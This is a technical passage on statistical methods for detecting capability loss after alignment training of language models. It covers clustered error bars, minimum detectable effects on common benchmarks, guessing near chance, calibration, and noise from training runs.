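*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six models of 6 to 7 billion parameters on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, which has 14 subjects. Differences between subjects made up about 5.5% of the variance in scores, which gives a rough value for ρ. If the same share held for MMLU and its subjects were clusters, the standard error of a 60% score would rise from 0.4 to 1.6 points (own calculation).

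*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2022) argues that the decision to cluster depends on how researchers collected the data and assigned the treatment. Clustering is appropriate if the sample contains only some of the clusters in the population of interest, or if whole clusters received the same treatment. Correlation within groups is not enough by itself. The paper also rejects the common practice in economics of clustering whenever it makes a noticeable difference to the standard error.

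In a before-and-after comparison, both models answer every question, so no group of questions is treated differently from another. The remaining question is whether the population contains clusters that are missing from the benchmark. For DROP it clearly does, because its makers could have chosen other passages and the 588 they used are of no special interest. The same is true of MGSM's problems and GSM-Symbolic's templates.

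Whether to cluster MMLU's error bars by subject depends on the claim. If a paper claims that a model got worse at these 57 subjects, the subjects are fixed strata, meaning that every version of the test would cover them with different questions, and no clustering is needed. If the claim is about academic knowledge in general, the subjects are a sample from a longer list, and a new version might contain different ones, so the error bar should be clustered by subject. The results can't show which approach is right, because they include no data on the subjects that were left out.

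A simulation in an earlier version of the paper, by Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), shows how much unnecessary clustering can inflate the standard error. The population had 100 clusters, and a treatment raised outcomes in half of them and lowered them by the same amount in the other half. Every random sample included people from all 100 clusters. The ordinary standard error was correct at 0.007, while the clustered one was 0.051, about seven times too large. The clustered standard error would have been correct if the 100 clusters had been randomly selected from 1,000. Alignment training that helps in some subjects and hurts in others would create the same pattern.

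Qiu found something similar on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, which he divided into 35 groups by subject and difficulty. The correlation within groups was high, at 0.40. Ordinary 95% intervals covered the true score 58% of the time when each draw contained only 12 of the groups, but 99% of the time when the mix of groups was fixed, even though the correlation was just as strong.

For a drop on the standard MMLU test, treating the subjects as fixed is the better default. Papers report MMLU as one established test, and its makers did not choose the subjects at random. *evalci* also treats the 14,042 questions as independent in its MMLU example. The resulting error bar supports a claim about these subjects only. An author claiming that a model lost knowledge in general needs the wider error bar, which treats the subjects as a random sample.

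The wider error bar could make even a large loss non-significant. In Mandujano Reyes's data, the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 scored 5.3 points lower than its base model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, with a paired standard error of 1.3 points. If the 14 subjects were a random sample, a correlation of just 0.033 between score changes on questions in the same subject would be enough to make this loss non-significant (own calculation).

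Mandujano Reyes also fitted a statistical model with effects for subjects and questions, and the standard error barely changed. However, that model assumes that each subject is equally hard for all six language models, so the subject effects cancel exactly in any comparison between them. It therefore cannot capture whether instruction tuning harmed some subjects more than others, which would widen the error bar on a drop.

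### Too few clusters

Clustered standard errors become unreliable when there are few clusters, because the calculation estimates the variation between clusters from only the clusters in the data. With one cluster, the deviations from the average add up to zero, so Miller's paired formula gives a standard error of zero however noisy the results are.

Qiu computed 95% intervals for samples of 40 SWE-bench tasks with a bootstrap that resampled whole software projects. The intervals became less reliable as the number of projects fell. They covered the true score 91% of the time with eight projects, 82% with four, 53% with two, and never with one.

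*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark paper, cites a guide by Cameron and Miller for a minimum of about 50 clusters. The paper adds that with 11 to 20 clusters, a test meant to have a 5% false-positive rate has a rate of 8 to 12%. Even with 50 clusters, simulations in *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (2026) found that standard clustered tests often had false-positive rates above 6%, although some corrected versions stayed close to 5%.

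Clustered standard errors are also less reliable when clusters differ greatly in size, because a few large ones can dominate the result. One dataset in *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, has 765 clusters, but the effective number is 10 to 12 times smaller. MMLU's 57 subjects are just above the usual minimum number of clusters and differ widely in size, so even a researcher with good reason to cluster by subject should treat the resulting p-value as approximate. MMLU-Pro has 14 subjects, which is well below the minimum.

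Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated clustered benchmarks with up to 100 questions and found that neither ordinary nor clustered confidence intervals contained the true value at the stated rate. For tests this small, they recommend a Bayesian model that estimates the differences between clusters directly.

Another solution is to estimate ρ from other data. Qiu estimated it from problems outside the evaluated set, or from earlier systems' results on the same benchmark, and multiplied the width of the ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect. Coverage rose to 93–98% on the concentrated samples from GSM-Symbolic and 94–95% on those from SWE-bench. A lab measuring a capability drop could do the same by estimating ρ from the question-by-question changes in its previous alignment runs, not from the scores.

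## What is the smallest drop that a benchmark can detect?

The minimum detectable effect (MDE) is the smallest true drop that a test will detect as statistically significant with a stated probability, usually 80%. Researchers who plan to compare a model before and after alignment training can estimate the MDE in advance. In a paired comparison, where both versions of the model answer the same questions, it depends on the number of questions and on how many answers change between correct and incorrect.

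### From the error bar to the detectable drop

A two-sided test at the 5% level calls a drop significant when the measured value is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Suppose the true drop is exactly 1.96 standard errors. Measured drops scatter evenly around the true one, so half of them fall short of the threshold and the test misses the loss half the time. To raise the power to 80%, the true drop must lie a further 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. The two distances add up to 2.80 standard errors. Since the paired standard error is close to √(f/n) for small drops,

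MDE ≈ 2.80 × √(f/n).

The factor rises to 3.24 for 90% power and falls to 2.49 for a one-sided test with 80% power (own calculation).

Kotawala checked the formula on three pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The scores within each pair differed by 6 to 10 points. He calculated how many questions each comparison needed for 80% power, then drew a random sample of that size 1,000 times. The difference was significant by McNemar's test in 80 to 83% of the samples.

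A drop can be statistically significant and still be smaller than the MDE. In the invented GSM8K example, with 1,319 questions and a flip rate of 13.2%, the MDE is 2.8 points, but the measured drop of 1.97 points has a p-value just under 0.05. If the true loss were 1.97 points, a second test with new questions would have only an even chance of detecting it. The 0.46-point gap between Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B on HellaSwag was also significant (p = 0.049), but Kotawala calculates that the benchmark would need about twice as many questions to detect a gap of that size with 80% power.

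Two comparisons on the same benchmark can have very different MDEs. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about videos, treats a 3.0-point gain from one technique as more informative than a 3.5-point gain from another on the same number of questions, because the first technique changed far fewer answers, which lowers its MDE. The paper also says that effects below the MDE are missed more often than they are found, but this is true only of effects below 1.96 standard errors. The test finds more than half of effects between 1.96 and 2.80 standard errors.

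### Nine common benchmarks

The table gives the MDE in percentage points for a single before-and-after comparison.

| Benchmark | Questions | f = 5% | f = 10% | f = 20% | f = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 4.9 | 6.9 | 9.8 | 12.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 8.9 | 10.9 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 6.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
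| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 1.25 | 1.53 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 1.14 | 1.40 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.29 |

(Own calculation: 2.80 × √(f/n), 80% power, two-sided 5% level, independent questions, one answer per question.)

None of the six smaller benchmarks can reliably detect a one-point drop, even if alignment training flips only 5% of the answers. Only ARC-Challenge and GSM8K are large enough to detect a two-point drop, and only at the lowest flip rate, 5%. The three large benchmarks can detect a one-point drop at flip rates of up to 10%. At 20%, the smallest drop they can detect is only slightly larger than one point.

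The appropriate column depends partly on the type of question, because written solutions flip more often than multiple-choice answers. Across the six compressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that Kübler and colleagues tested, the flip rate was 2.5 to 10.3% on MMLU-Pro but 11.5 to 18.9% on the mathematics benchmark. If alignment training behaves similarly, the 10% and 20% columns are more realistic for GSM8K and MATH-500.

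The top left corner of the table is approximate. On HumanEval, a 5% flip rate means about eight flips, and a 4.9-point drop is a net loss of eight answers, so every flip would have to be a loss. In the exact test, eight losses and no gains give a two-sided p-value of 0.008, but seven losses and one gain give 0.07. With five flips or fewer, no result can be significant (own calculation).

The size of a benchmark strongly affects which losses it can detect. Rahimov (2026), in *Capability-Specific Degradation of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct before and after reducing its weights to 4-bit numbers. Its score fell by 8.9 points on GSM8K, 1.7 on HellaSwag and 1.5 on ARC-Challenge. The losses on GSM8K and HellaSwag exceed the MDE at all four flip rates. The loss on ARC-Challenge, a smaller benchmark than HellaSwag, is nearly as large as the HellaSwag loss but is below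 the MDE at all four rates. At a flip rate of 10%, its p-value would be about 0.10 (own calculation).

### How many questions does a small drop need?

Solving the formula for n gives the number of questions needed to detect a true drop δ:

n ≈ 7.85 × f/δ²,

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding, and f and δ are fractions, so that one point is 0.01.

| True drop | f = 5% | f = 10% | f = 20% | f = 30% |
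|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 15,700 | 31,400 | 62,800 | 94,200 |
| 1 point | 3,920 | 7,850 | 15,700 | 23,500 |
| 2 points | 980 | 1,960 | 3,920 | 5,890 |
| 3 points | 440 | 870 | 1,740 | 2,620 |

(Own calculation, rounded.)

Halving the drop to be detected quadruples the number of questions needed. Kübler and colleagues mention a user who wants to detect a loss of 0.2 points with 95% probability, and point out that the number of questions this takes can't be calculated without the flip rate. At a flip rate of 10%, their one-sided test would need about 270,000 questions (own calculation), more than ten times the number in their whole test suite.

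Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, close to the 870 in the table, but he makes a different assumption about the variance. In his example, the score on a question is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, which removes the randomness of single answers. He assumes that these scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for both models, with a correlation of 0.5, and puts the variance of the difference at 1/9. A flip rate of about 11% would give the same variance.

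This example seems to contain an error. Each model's scores have a variance of 1/12 and their covariance is 1/24, so the variance of the difference is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, not 1/9, and about 730 questions are enough. If each model gives only one right-or-wrong answer per question, under the same assumptions about difficulty, randomness in the answers adds 1/6 to each model's variance. The variance of the difference rises to 5/12, and detecting a three-point difference takes about 3,630 questions (own calculation). Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. With single answers and a flip rate of 10%, a benchmark of that size can detect a drop of 2.8 points.

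Researchers have to estimate the flip rate before running a study. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) examined 144 models submitted to SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark with separate validation and test questions. Across pairs of models, the rate of agreement on the validation questions had a correlation of 0.99 with the rate of agreement on the test questions. A lab could therefore estimate the flip rate from a few hundred spare questions or from an earlier run of the same recipe.

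Before seeing the results, the developers should choose the smallest loss that would matter to them and use it as the drop in the formula. Some researchers instead use the drop they measured, but Card and colleagues advise against this because the resulting power only restates the p-value. A measured drop with a p-value of exactly 0.05 gives a power of about 50% on any benchmark.

### One row with related questions

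All these figures assume independent questions. Clustering multiplies the variance by a factor called the design effect, and so multiplies the MDE by the square root of that factor. Kotawala measured design effects on MMLU-Pro from the question-by-question differences within nine pairs of neighbouring models on a leaderboard, treating the 14 subjects as clusters. The next table applies three of these values to the MMLU-Pro row.

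| Design effect on MMLU-Pro | f = 5% | f = 10% | f = 20% | f = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent questions) | 0.57 | 0.81 | 1.14 | 1.40 |
| 1.88 (median pair) | 0.78 | 1.11 | 1.57 | 1.92 |
| 6.74 (third-highest, ranks 5 and 6) | 1.48 | 2.10 | 2.97 | 3.63 |
| 31.5 (highest, ranks 4 and 5) | 3.21 | 4.53 | 6.41 | 7.85 |

(Own calculation: MDE in points, multiplied by the square root of the design effect.)

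For the median pair, pairing removed nearly all of the correlation within subjects. Differences between subjects made up about 5.5% of the variance in Mandujano Reyes's MMLU-Pro scores. With 859 questions per subject, that would imply a design effect of about 48 for a single score (own calculation). The median design effect for the paired differences is below 2.

The highest value comes from two models whose scores differed by 6.6 points, mostly because of a few subjects. If the questions were independent, 432 would have been enough to detect that gap. Treating the subjects as clusters raised the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than MMLU-Pro contains. Alignment training that harms performance in only a few subjects could have the same effect. The larger MDEs apply only to claims about academic knowledge in general, not to claims about these 14 subjects.

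### What low power does to a body of research

Suppose many labs use the same alignment recipe, and each tests the resulting model on its own set of 500 questions, the same number as in MATH-500. At every lab, alignment training flips 10% of the answers and causes the same true loss. The table shows what the labs would find.

| True loss | Studies with a significant result | Average size of the significant differences | Significant results that show a gain |
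|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 6% | 3.4 points | 16% |
| 1 point | 11% | 3.4 points | 4% |
| 2 points | 29% | 3.7 points | 0.1% |
| 4 points | 81% | 4.5 points | almost none |

(Own calculation: normal approximation, two-sided test at the 5% level. The average ignores the direction of the difference.)

With 500 questions, only differences of at least 2.8 points are significant. If the true loss is one point, every significant result overstates it by a factor of at least 2.8, and the average one by a factor of 3.4. The average significant difference is nearly the same whether the true loss is half a point, one point or two points, so a significant drop of 3.5 points in such a study is a poor guide to the size of the true loss.

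If the true loss is half a point, about one in six of the significant results would have the wrong sign, showing an improvement after alignment training. Card and colleagues discuss both problems using terms from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin, who call an exaggerated result a Type M (magnitude) error and a reversed one a Type S (sign) error.

Card and colleagues simulated the case in the third row, where two models differ by two points on 500 questions and disagree on 10% of them. Power was about 25% and the average exaggeration factor was 1.9, slightly worse than the 29% and 1.8 from the normal approximation. With 2,000 questions, power rose to nearly 80% and the exaggeration factor fell to 1.1.

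Low power can mislead readers in opposite directions, depending on which results get published. With a true loss of one point, 89 of 100 labs would find no significant difference. If they all reported that alignment training caused no loss, readers would conclude that the loss was zero. If only the other 11 published, the loss would appear to be more than three points. The average of all 100 measured drops would be close to the true loss, which is a good reason to report a drop and its standard error even when the result is not significant.

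Card and colleagues wrote their paper when researchers mostly compared language models on GLUE, a collection of sentence-classification tasks. They collected 119 accuracy comparisons from 14 papers, most of which had not reported a significance test on the test set. From the usual size of improvements and the usual agreement between models, they estimated that only 46% of the comparisons had adequate power. On three tasks, the average claimed improvement was smaller than the MDE:

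| GLUE task | Test items | Estimated MDE | Average claimed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 points | 1.72 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 points | 0.63 points |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 points | 0.57 points |

They suggested that researchers consider retiring MRPC and SST-2 as tests for comparing models. Yet all six of the smaller benchmarks in the earlier table have a higher MDE than either, even at a flip rate of 5%. The GLUE models scored above 90% and their answers rarely differed, so MRPC and SST-2 could detect smaller differences than a benchmark of similar size can for most small models today. The two tests were inadequate because the improvements had become even smaller. A benchmark with an MDE of three points is adequate for finding a ten-point loss.

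The problem has largely persisted on newer benchmarks. Kotawala compared models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, Winogrande and GSM8K. In 11 of the 40 comparisons, the benchmark had too few questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. This was true of all seven gaps of up to two points, four of the ten between two and five points, and none of the larger ones. For the four gaps between one and two points, the benchmark typically needed about four times as many questions as it had. Before-and-after studies may detect somewhat smaller drops with the same number of questions, because most of Kotawala's comparisons were between models from different families, which tend to disagree more than a model and its fine-tuned descendant do.

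Some newer benchmarks are even smaller. Wang notes that leading tests of AI agents often have fewer than 1,000 tasks, and Terminal-Bench has fewer than 100. With 100 tasks and a flip rate of 10%, the MDE is 8.9 points (own calculation).

### Detecting smaller drops with the same questions

When a model's answers vary from run to run, asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces the noise. On HumanEval, Wang finds that a paired difference typically needs to be about 8 points to be significant with one answer per question, but only 2 to 4 points after averaging. A test would detect a true difference of exactly that size only half the time. For 80% power, the true difference must be about 11 points with one answer per question, or 3 to 6 points after averaging (own calculation: Wang's figures multiplied by 2.80/1.96).

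Averaging several answers per question helps most when the two models are closely related. For Wang's two training runs from one checkpoint, the noise from sampling answers was about six times as large as the noise from the choice of questions. Averaging 36 answers per question would have let the researchers detect differences about a quarter as large. Averaging cannot reduce the noise from the choice of questions, and Wang warns that it needs care when the change under study makes a model's answers more or less varied, as alignment training may do.

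Another method saves computation by leaving out questions that are unlikely to flip. Questions that do not flip have no effect on the p-value of McNemar's test, and Kübler and colleagues show that removing them does not change the power either. With a normal approximation, power depends only on δ√(n/f). If a researcher could remove every question that does not flip, n would shrink to nf, the drop would grow to δ/f, and the flip rate would become 1. The new value, (δ/f)√(nf), still equals δ√(n/f).

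Nobody knows in advance which questions will flip, so the team had to predict them. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, with deliberately high randomness, and removed the 5,604 questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time. They report that 6,807 questions remained, although subtracting 5,604 from 12,032 leaves 6,428. They then checked how many flips the shorter test kept for two compressed versions of the model.

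| Compressed version | Flips on all 12,032 questions | Flips on the 6,807 kept | Share of flips kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 2,472 | 2,116 | 86% |
| 8-bit attention and its cache | 1,864 | 1,662 | 89% |

(Own calculation for the last column.)

A random selection of 6,807 questions would have missed about 43% of the flips. The shorter test misses 11 to 14% of them, so it loses a little power. If the missing flips have the same mix of losses and gains as the rest, the z-score falls by 6 to 7% (own calculation).

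The ten preliminary runs also require about 120,000 answers. Each later test saves 5,225, so the method reduces the total only after about 23 tests (own calculation). It suits a lab that compares many versions of one model, which is the use Kübler and colleagues have in mind. The drop also looks larger on the shortened test than on the full one, because nearly the same net loss is spread over fewer questions, so it should not appear beside ordinary MMLU-Pro scores.

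The shortcut carries a further risk for alignment training. Compression adds small errors, which mostly affect questions the model was already unsure about. A model that learns to refuse certain requests may also fail questions it used to get right every time, and the shortened test leaves those questions out. Before relying on the shortened test, a lab should run the full benchmark on at least one aligned model and check how many of the losses fall among the removed questions.

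## What changes when a small model scores close to guessing?

Some small models score barely above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option tests such as ARC-Challenge and MMLU. Their scores on these tests have little room to fall, and lucky guesses can hide the losses that do occur.

### Knowing or guessing

A simple way to describe such scores is to assume that the model knows the answers to a share q of the questions and guesses evenly among the k options on the rest. Its expected accuracy is then

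accuracy = q + (1 − q)/k.

Solving for q gives the share that the model can lose:

q = (k × accuracy − 1)/(k − 1).

If a model loses the answer to a k-option question during alignment training, it still has a 1/k chance of guessing correctly. The expected drop in accuracy is therefore the share of answers lost multiplied by 1 − 1/k. With four options, losing the answers to 4% of the questions lowers the expected score by only 3 points.

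A model that scores 27% on a four-option test knows about 2.7% of the answers, after correcting for guessing. If it forgets all of them, its score falls to 25%, so a two-point drop can mean the model has lost everything the benchmark could measure. Even models well above chance have less to lose than their scores suggest. Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, applied the same correction to a 7-billion-parameter model that answers about 49% of MMLU correctly, and found that it could forget at most 32.3% of the answers.

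On a small benchmark, even the score before alignment training is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for a score of 27% on ARC-Challenge runs from 24.5% to 29.5%, so the model might know anywhere from none to about 6% of the answers (own calculation).

### Guesses also flip

If two models guess independently among four options, the first is right and the second wrong on 1/4 × 3/4 = 18.75% of questions. The reverse happens equally often, so the flip rate is 37.5%. At this flip rate, the MDE is 5.0 points on ARC-Challenge and 1.4 points on MMLU.

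The table extends the calculation to models that can answer some questions without guessing. It assumes that both versions can answer the same questions and guess independently on the rest.

| Accuracy before training | Share known | Largest possible drop | Flip rate from guessing | MDE, ARC-Challenge | MDE, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 2.7% | 2 points | 36.5% | 4.9 points | 1.4 points |
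| 30% | 6.7% | 5 points | 35.0% | 4.8 points | 1.4 points |
| 40% | 20.0% | 15 points | 30.0% | 4.5 points | 1.3 points |
| 60% | 46.7% | 35 points | 20.0% | 3.7 points | 1.1 points |

(Own calculation: four options, 80% power, two-sided 5% level, independent questions.)

If a model scores 27% before alignment training, a significance test on ARC-Challenge would miss a complete loss of knowledge about four times in five. MMLU has twelve times as many questions, so the same test there would detect the loss 97% of the time (own calculation). A finding of no significant loss on ARC-Challenge is therefore almost no evidence that such a model kept its knowledge.

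Harmon and colleagues calculate their allowance for lucky guesses by multiplying the estimated share of lucky guesses before training by the overall error rate after training. For pure guessers, this gives the correct 18.75% in each direction. For better models the allowance is too small, because questions the model had to guess before training have a higher than average error rate afterwards. If two versions with 60% accuracy know exactly the same answers, guessing produces losses on 10% of questions, but the formula subtracts only 5.3%, so the remaining 4.7% would look like forgetting (own calculation).

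### Why real models usually flip less

Many evaluations compute the probability that the model gives to each option and count the most probable one as its choice, rather than having the model write an answer. A model that can't identify the right answer will therefore still make the same choice every time it gets the same question. The aligned model keeps many of these arbitrary preferences, and its choice changes only if training makes another option the most probable.

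*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten pretraining seeds for each size. Models with different seeds share no weights, yet on two science tests, ARC-Easy and SciQ, their answers agreed about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Part of that agreement comes from shared knowledge, since these models beat guessing on both tests. But a model and its aligned version have much more in common than two separate pretraining runs, so they should normally agree more often.

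*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) studied the 410-million-parameter models from this collection, using 8 seeds and 10 checkpoints from each run. Among the MMLU questions the models got right, results varied most between seeds on those where the correct option was only just ahead (a correlation of −0.57). A flip rate of 37.5% is therefore a cautious assumption for probability-based scoring, though it is more realistic when the model writes its answers with some randomness.

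### Where the guessing model fails

When guessing, some models prefer one answer letter, and alignment training can change which one. Suppose a model with no knowledge always chooses A before training and always B afterwards. If A is correct on 24% of MMLU's questions and B on 27%, the score rises by 3 points and 51% of the answers change between right and wrong. McNemar's test gives a p-value below 0.00001, although the model has learned nothing (own calculation with invented shares). Reporting how often the model chooses each letter before and after training would reveal this shift.

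Partial knowledge also breaks the formula's assumptions. A model that rules out two of the four options and guesses between the others scores 50%, but the formula treats this as knowing a third of the answers and guessing the rest. A model that falls for a common misconception can score below 25%, which would make q negative.

The estimate of q also depends on how the evaluator asks the question. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting weights. After 210 billion tokens (pieces of text), the models averaged 25.86% on standard MMLU, where they choose among the letters A to D. The same models averaged 37.47% in the cloze format, which compares the probabilities of the full answer texts. The formula gives a q of 1.1% for the first score and 16.6% for the second (own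 calculation), so the letter format missed some of what the models had learned.

After alignment training, a model's score may drop because it answers in the wrong format. Harmon and colleagues inspected individual answers from some models trained on code reasoning and found that some answered with a number where the test required a letter. They caution that a measured loss may mean the test no longer brings out knowledge the model still has.

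### A quiet score can be uninformative

Scores near chance sometimes vary very little between training runs, even when they don't measure capability precisely. A model that always answers A gets the same score with every seed, so the standard deviation across seeds is zero, but it would get that score even if alignment training had erased everything it knew.

Haupt and colleagues measured how much the result on each question varied between seeds in the 410-million-parameter panel. The median standard deviation was 0.071 on MMLU, where the models were near chance, and 0.261 on HellaSwag, where they did much better. Haupt and colleagues warn that near-chance benchmarks "will mechanically look quieter" because the variance of a right-or-wrong score is largest at 50% accuracy. That effect is small at 25% accuracy, where the standard deviation of a single answer is 0.43 instead of 0.50. After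 adjusting for it, they still found about three times as much noise on HellaSwag as on MMLU (0.62 against 0.20).

The size of this gap is uncertain. Haupt and colleagues describe the data as right-or-wrong scores, but their formula gives a standard deviation of 0.11 when just one of a question's 80 answers differs from the rest (own calculation). The MMLU figure is lower, at 0.071, so it probably reflects answer probabilities instead. They also excluded questions with very low or very high average scores, which left only 2,029 of HellaSwag's 10,042 questions, the ones on which seeds are most likely to disagree.

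A low standard deviation is useful only if the score would change when the model's ability changes. When van der Wal and colleagues searched for training runs that had gone wrong, they used only the four tasks on which all their models beat guessing. They left out ARC-Challenge and three other tasks on which every model size scored at chance. On the four tasks they kept, two of the ten largest models were outliers, and both had also shown spikes in their training loss.

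Near-chance scores can also be noisy. In the 2024 experiment by Madaan and colleagues, standard MMLU scores varied more between seeds than scores on the cloze version, with a standard deviation of 0.49 points against 0.12. They also rose much less steadily during pretraining. On a scale where 1 means a rise at every checkpoint and 0 means no trend, standard MMLU reached 0.09 and the cloze version 0.95.

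The cloze format is not always better. When the team trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer, its standard MMLU score jumped at around 800 billion tokens and overtook the cloze score. A before-and-after study should test both versions in the same format, one in which the original model scores clearly above chance. Written answers remove the guessing floor, but scores still can't fall below zero. The ten 7-billion-parameter models averaged 4.1% on GSM8K, so their average could fall by at most 4.1 points.

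### Do answer probabilities solve the problem?

An evaluator can record the probability that the model gives to the correct option instead of marking the answer right or wrong. This continuous score can fall from 40% to 30% even if the model's choice stays the same. The paired comparison works as before. D is the change in probability on each question, and the standard error is the standard deviation of D divided by √n.

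Madaan and colleagues found that continuous scores had much higher signal-to-noise ratios, which they defined as the average score divided by its standard deviation across seeds. Under this definition, the score expected from guessing counts as signal. That score is 25%, or 50% for COPA, a small test of cause and effect with two options per question. The table also shows the ratios after subtracting it.

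| Benchmark | Accuracy, published | Probability, published | Accuracy, above chance | Probability, above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, standard | 52 | 348 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| MMLU, cloze | 303 | 678 | 101 | 50 |
| ARC-Challenge | 46 | 382 | 17 | 26 |
| HellaSwag | 608 | 1,921 | 391 | 226 |
| COPA | 39 | 662 | 14 | 46 |

(Own calculation for the last two columns, from the published averages and ratios.)

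On standard MMLU, the nearly sevenfold advantage disappears. The average probability of the correct answer was 25.11%, so falling back to guessing would lower it by only 0.11 points. Using probabilities still works better on ARC-Challenge and COPA, but worse on HellaSwag and the cloze version of MMLU.

*Signal and Noise* offers stronger evidence for continuous scores because it defines signal as the spread between different models, so a floor shared by all models does not add to the signal. Its continuous score, bits per byte, is the number of bits needed to encode the correct answer under the model's probabilities, divided by the answer's length in bytes. Lower values are better. For models with 1 billion parameters, switching from accuracy to bits per byte raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 9.8 to 35.9 on MMLU and from 6.6 to 44.8 on ARC-Challenge. However, these models differed in their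 pretraining data. Alignment training also changes how a model phrases answers and how confident it is, and both affect bits per byte.

### Lost capability or changed confidence?

Suppose a model answers half the questions correctly on a four-option multiple-choice test. On each question, it gives its choice a probability of 40% and each other option 20%. After alignment training, it makes the same choices but gives each one a probability of 91% and each other option 3%.

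| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Average probability of the correct option | 30% | 47% |
| Average bits to encode the correct option | 1.8 | 2.6 |

(Own calculation.)

The model appears much better when measured by average probability and much worse when measured in bits, although none of its answers changed. The change was in calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

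Real models show a similar pattern. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared the expected calibration error of base models and their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU-Pro. This error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
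| Gemma-3-1B | 11.2% | 14.2% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7% | 28.1% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |

Accuracy hardly moved in the Qwen models and rose in Gemma-3-1B, but all three became far too confident. Hu and colleagues count this overconfidence as part of the alignment tax. It harms anyone who relies on the model's confidence, but it does not show that the model has become less able to answer correctly.

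Temperature scaling can help separate a change in confidence from a loss of ability. It adjusts all of a model's probabilities with a single number, making the model more or less confident without changing the order of the options. A researcher could fit this number for each model on spare questions, then compare bits per answer on the benchmark. If the loss disappears after the adjustment, it came from a change in confidence. If some loss remains, the aligned model is worse at telling right options from wrong ones, at least in that format.

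Large changes in probability can also accompany a real loss that accuracy misses. Colasurdo and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Welsh text, then on anime images and finally on medical abstracts. This was not alignment training, and they ran the text stages with only one seed. After the image stage, the model's perplexity on general English text, a measure of how badly it predicts each next word, was 17 times that of the original model. Its perplexity on Welsh rose from 9.6 to 4,634. Training on the medical abstracts brought the English figure back to normal, so that ability had probably survived. The Welsh figure fell only to 40.8, almost exactly its value before the Welsh training. Yet after the image stage, when perplexity was highest, accuracy on a 570-question sample of MMLU was only 0.9 points below the original model's, or about five questions.

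## How much of a drop comes from the training run or the evaluation settings?

The error bars so far are for the difference between two fixed checkpoints, but a claim about a training method must also account for differences between training runs. The evaluation settings can also bias the comparison. For instance, if the scoring program parses one checkpoint's answers more reliably than the other's, the measured drop shifts by an amount that no error bar includes.

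### Three sources of noise

Suppose a lab trains the same starting model S times with different seeds, and tests every model on n questions with K sampled answers to each. The variance of the average drop is then roughly

Var(drop) = Q/n + A/(nK) + T/S.

Q measures how much the expected change differs between questions, A how much the answers vary when a model gets the same question again, and T how much the true drop differs between training runs. (The formula slightly overstates the second term when S is above 1, because every extra training run also supplies new answers.)

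More questions reduce the first two terms, and more answers per question reduce only the second. Only more training runs reduce the third.

### Why repeated runs miss part of the noise

Wang calls the first term data noise and the second prediction noise. For example, on a test of 100 questions, one hypothetical model always solves the same 50 and never the others, while another has an even chance on every question. Both score about 50%, with a standard error of 5 points. If a researcher repeats the test 20 times, the first model's score stays the same, while the second's varies with a standard deviation of 5 points (own calculation). The first score therefore looks exact, although a new set of 100 questions could easily have put it at 45% or 55%.

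Real models fall between these extremes, and the balance between data noise and prediction noise depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are. On CRUXEval, a test of code understanding, Wang found more data noise at a temperature of 0.2 and more prediction noise at 0.8, but the total noise was about the same. Lowering the temperature makes repeated runs agree more closely, but it doesn't make the score a better measure of skill.

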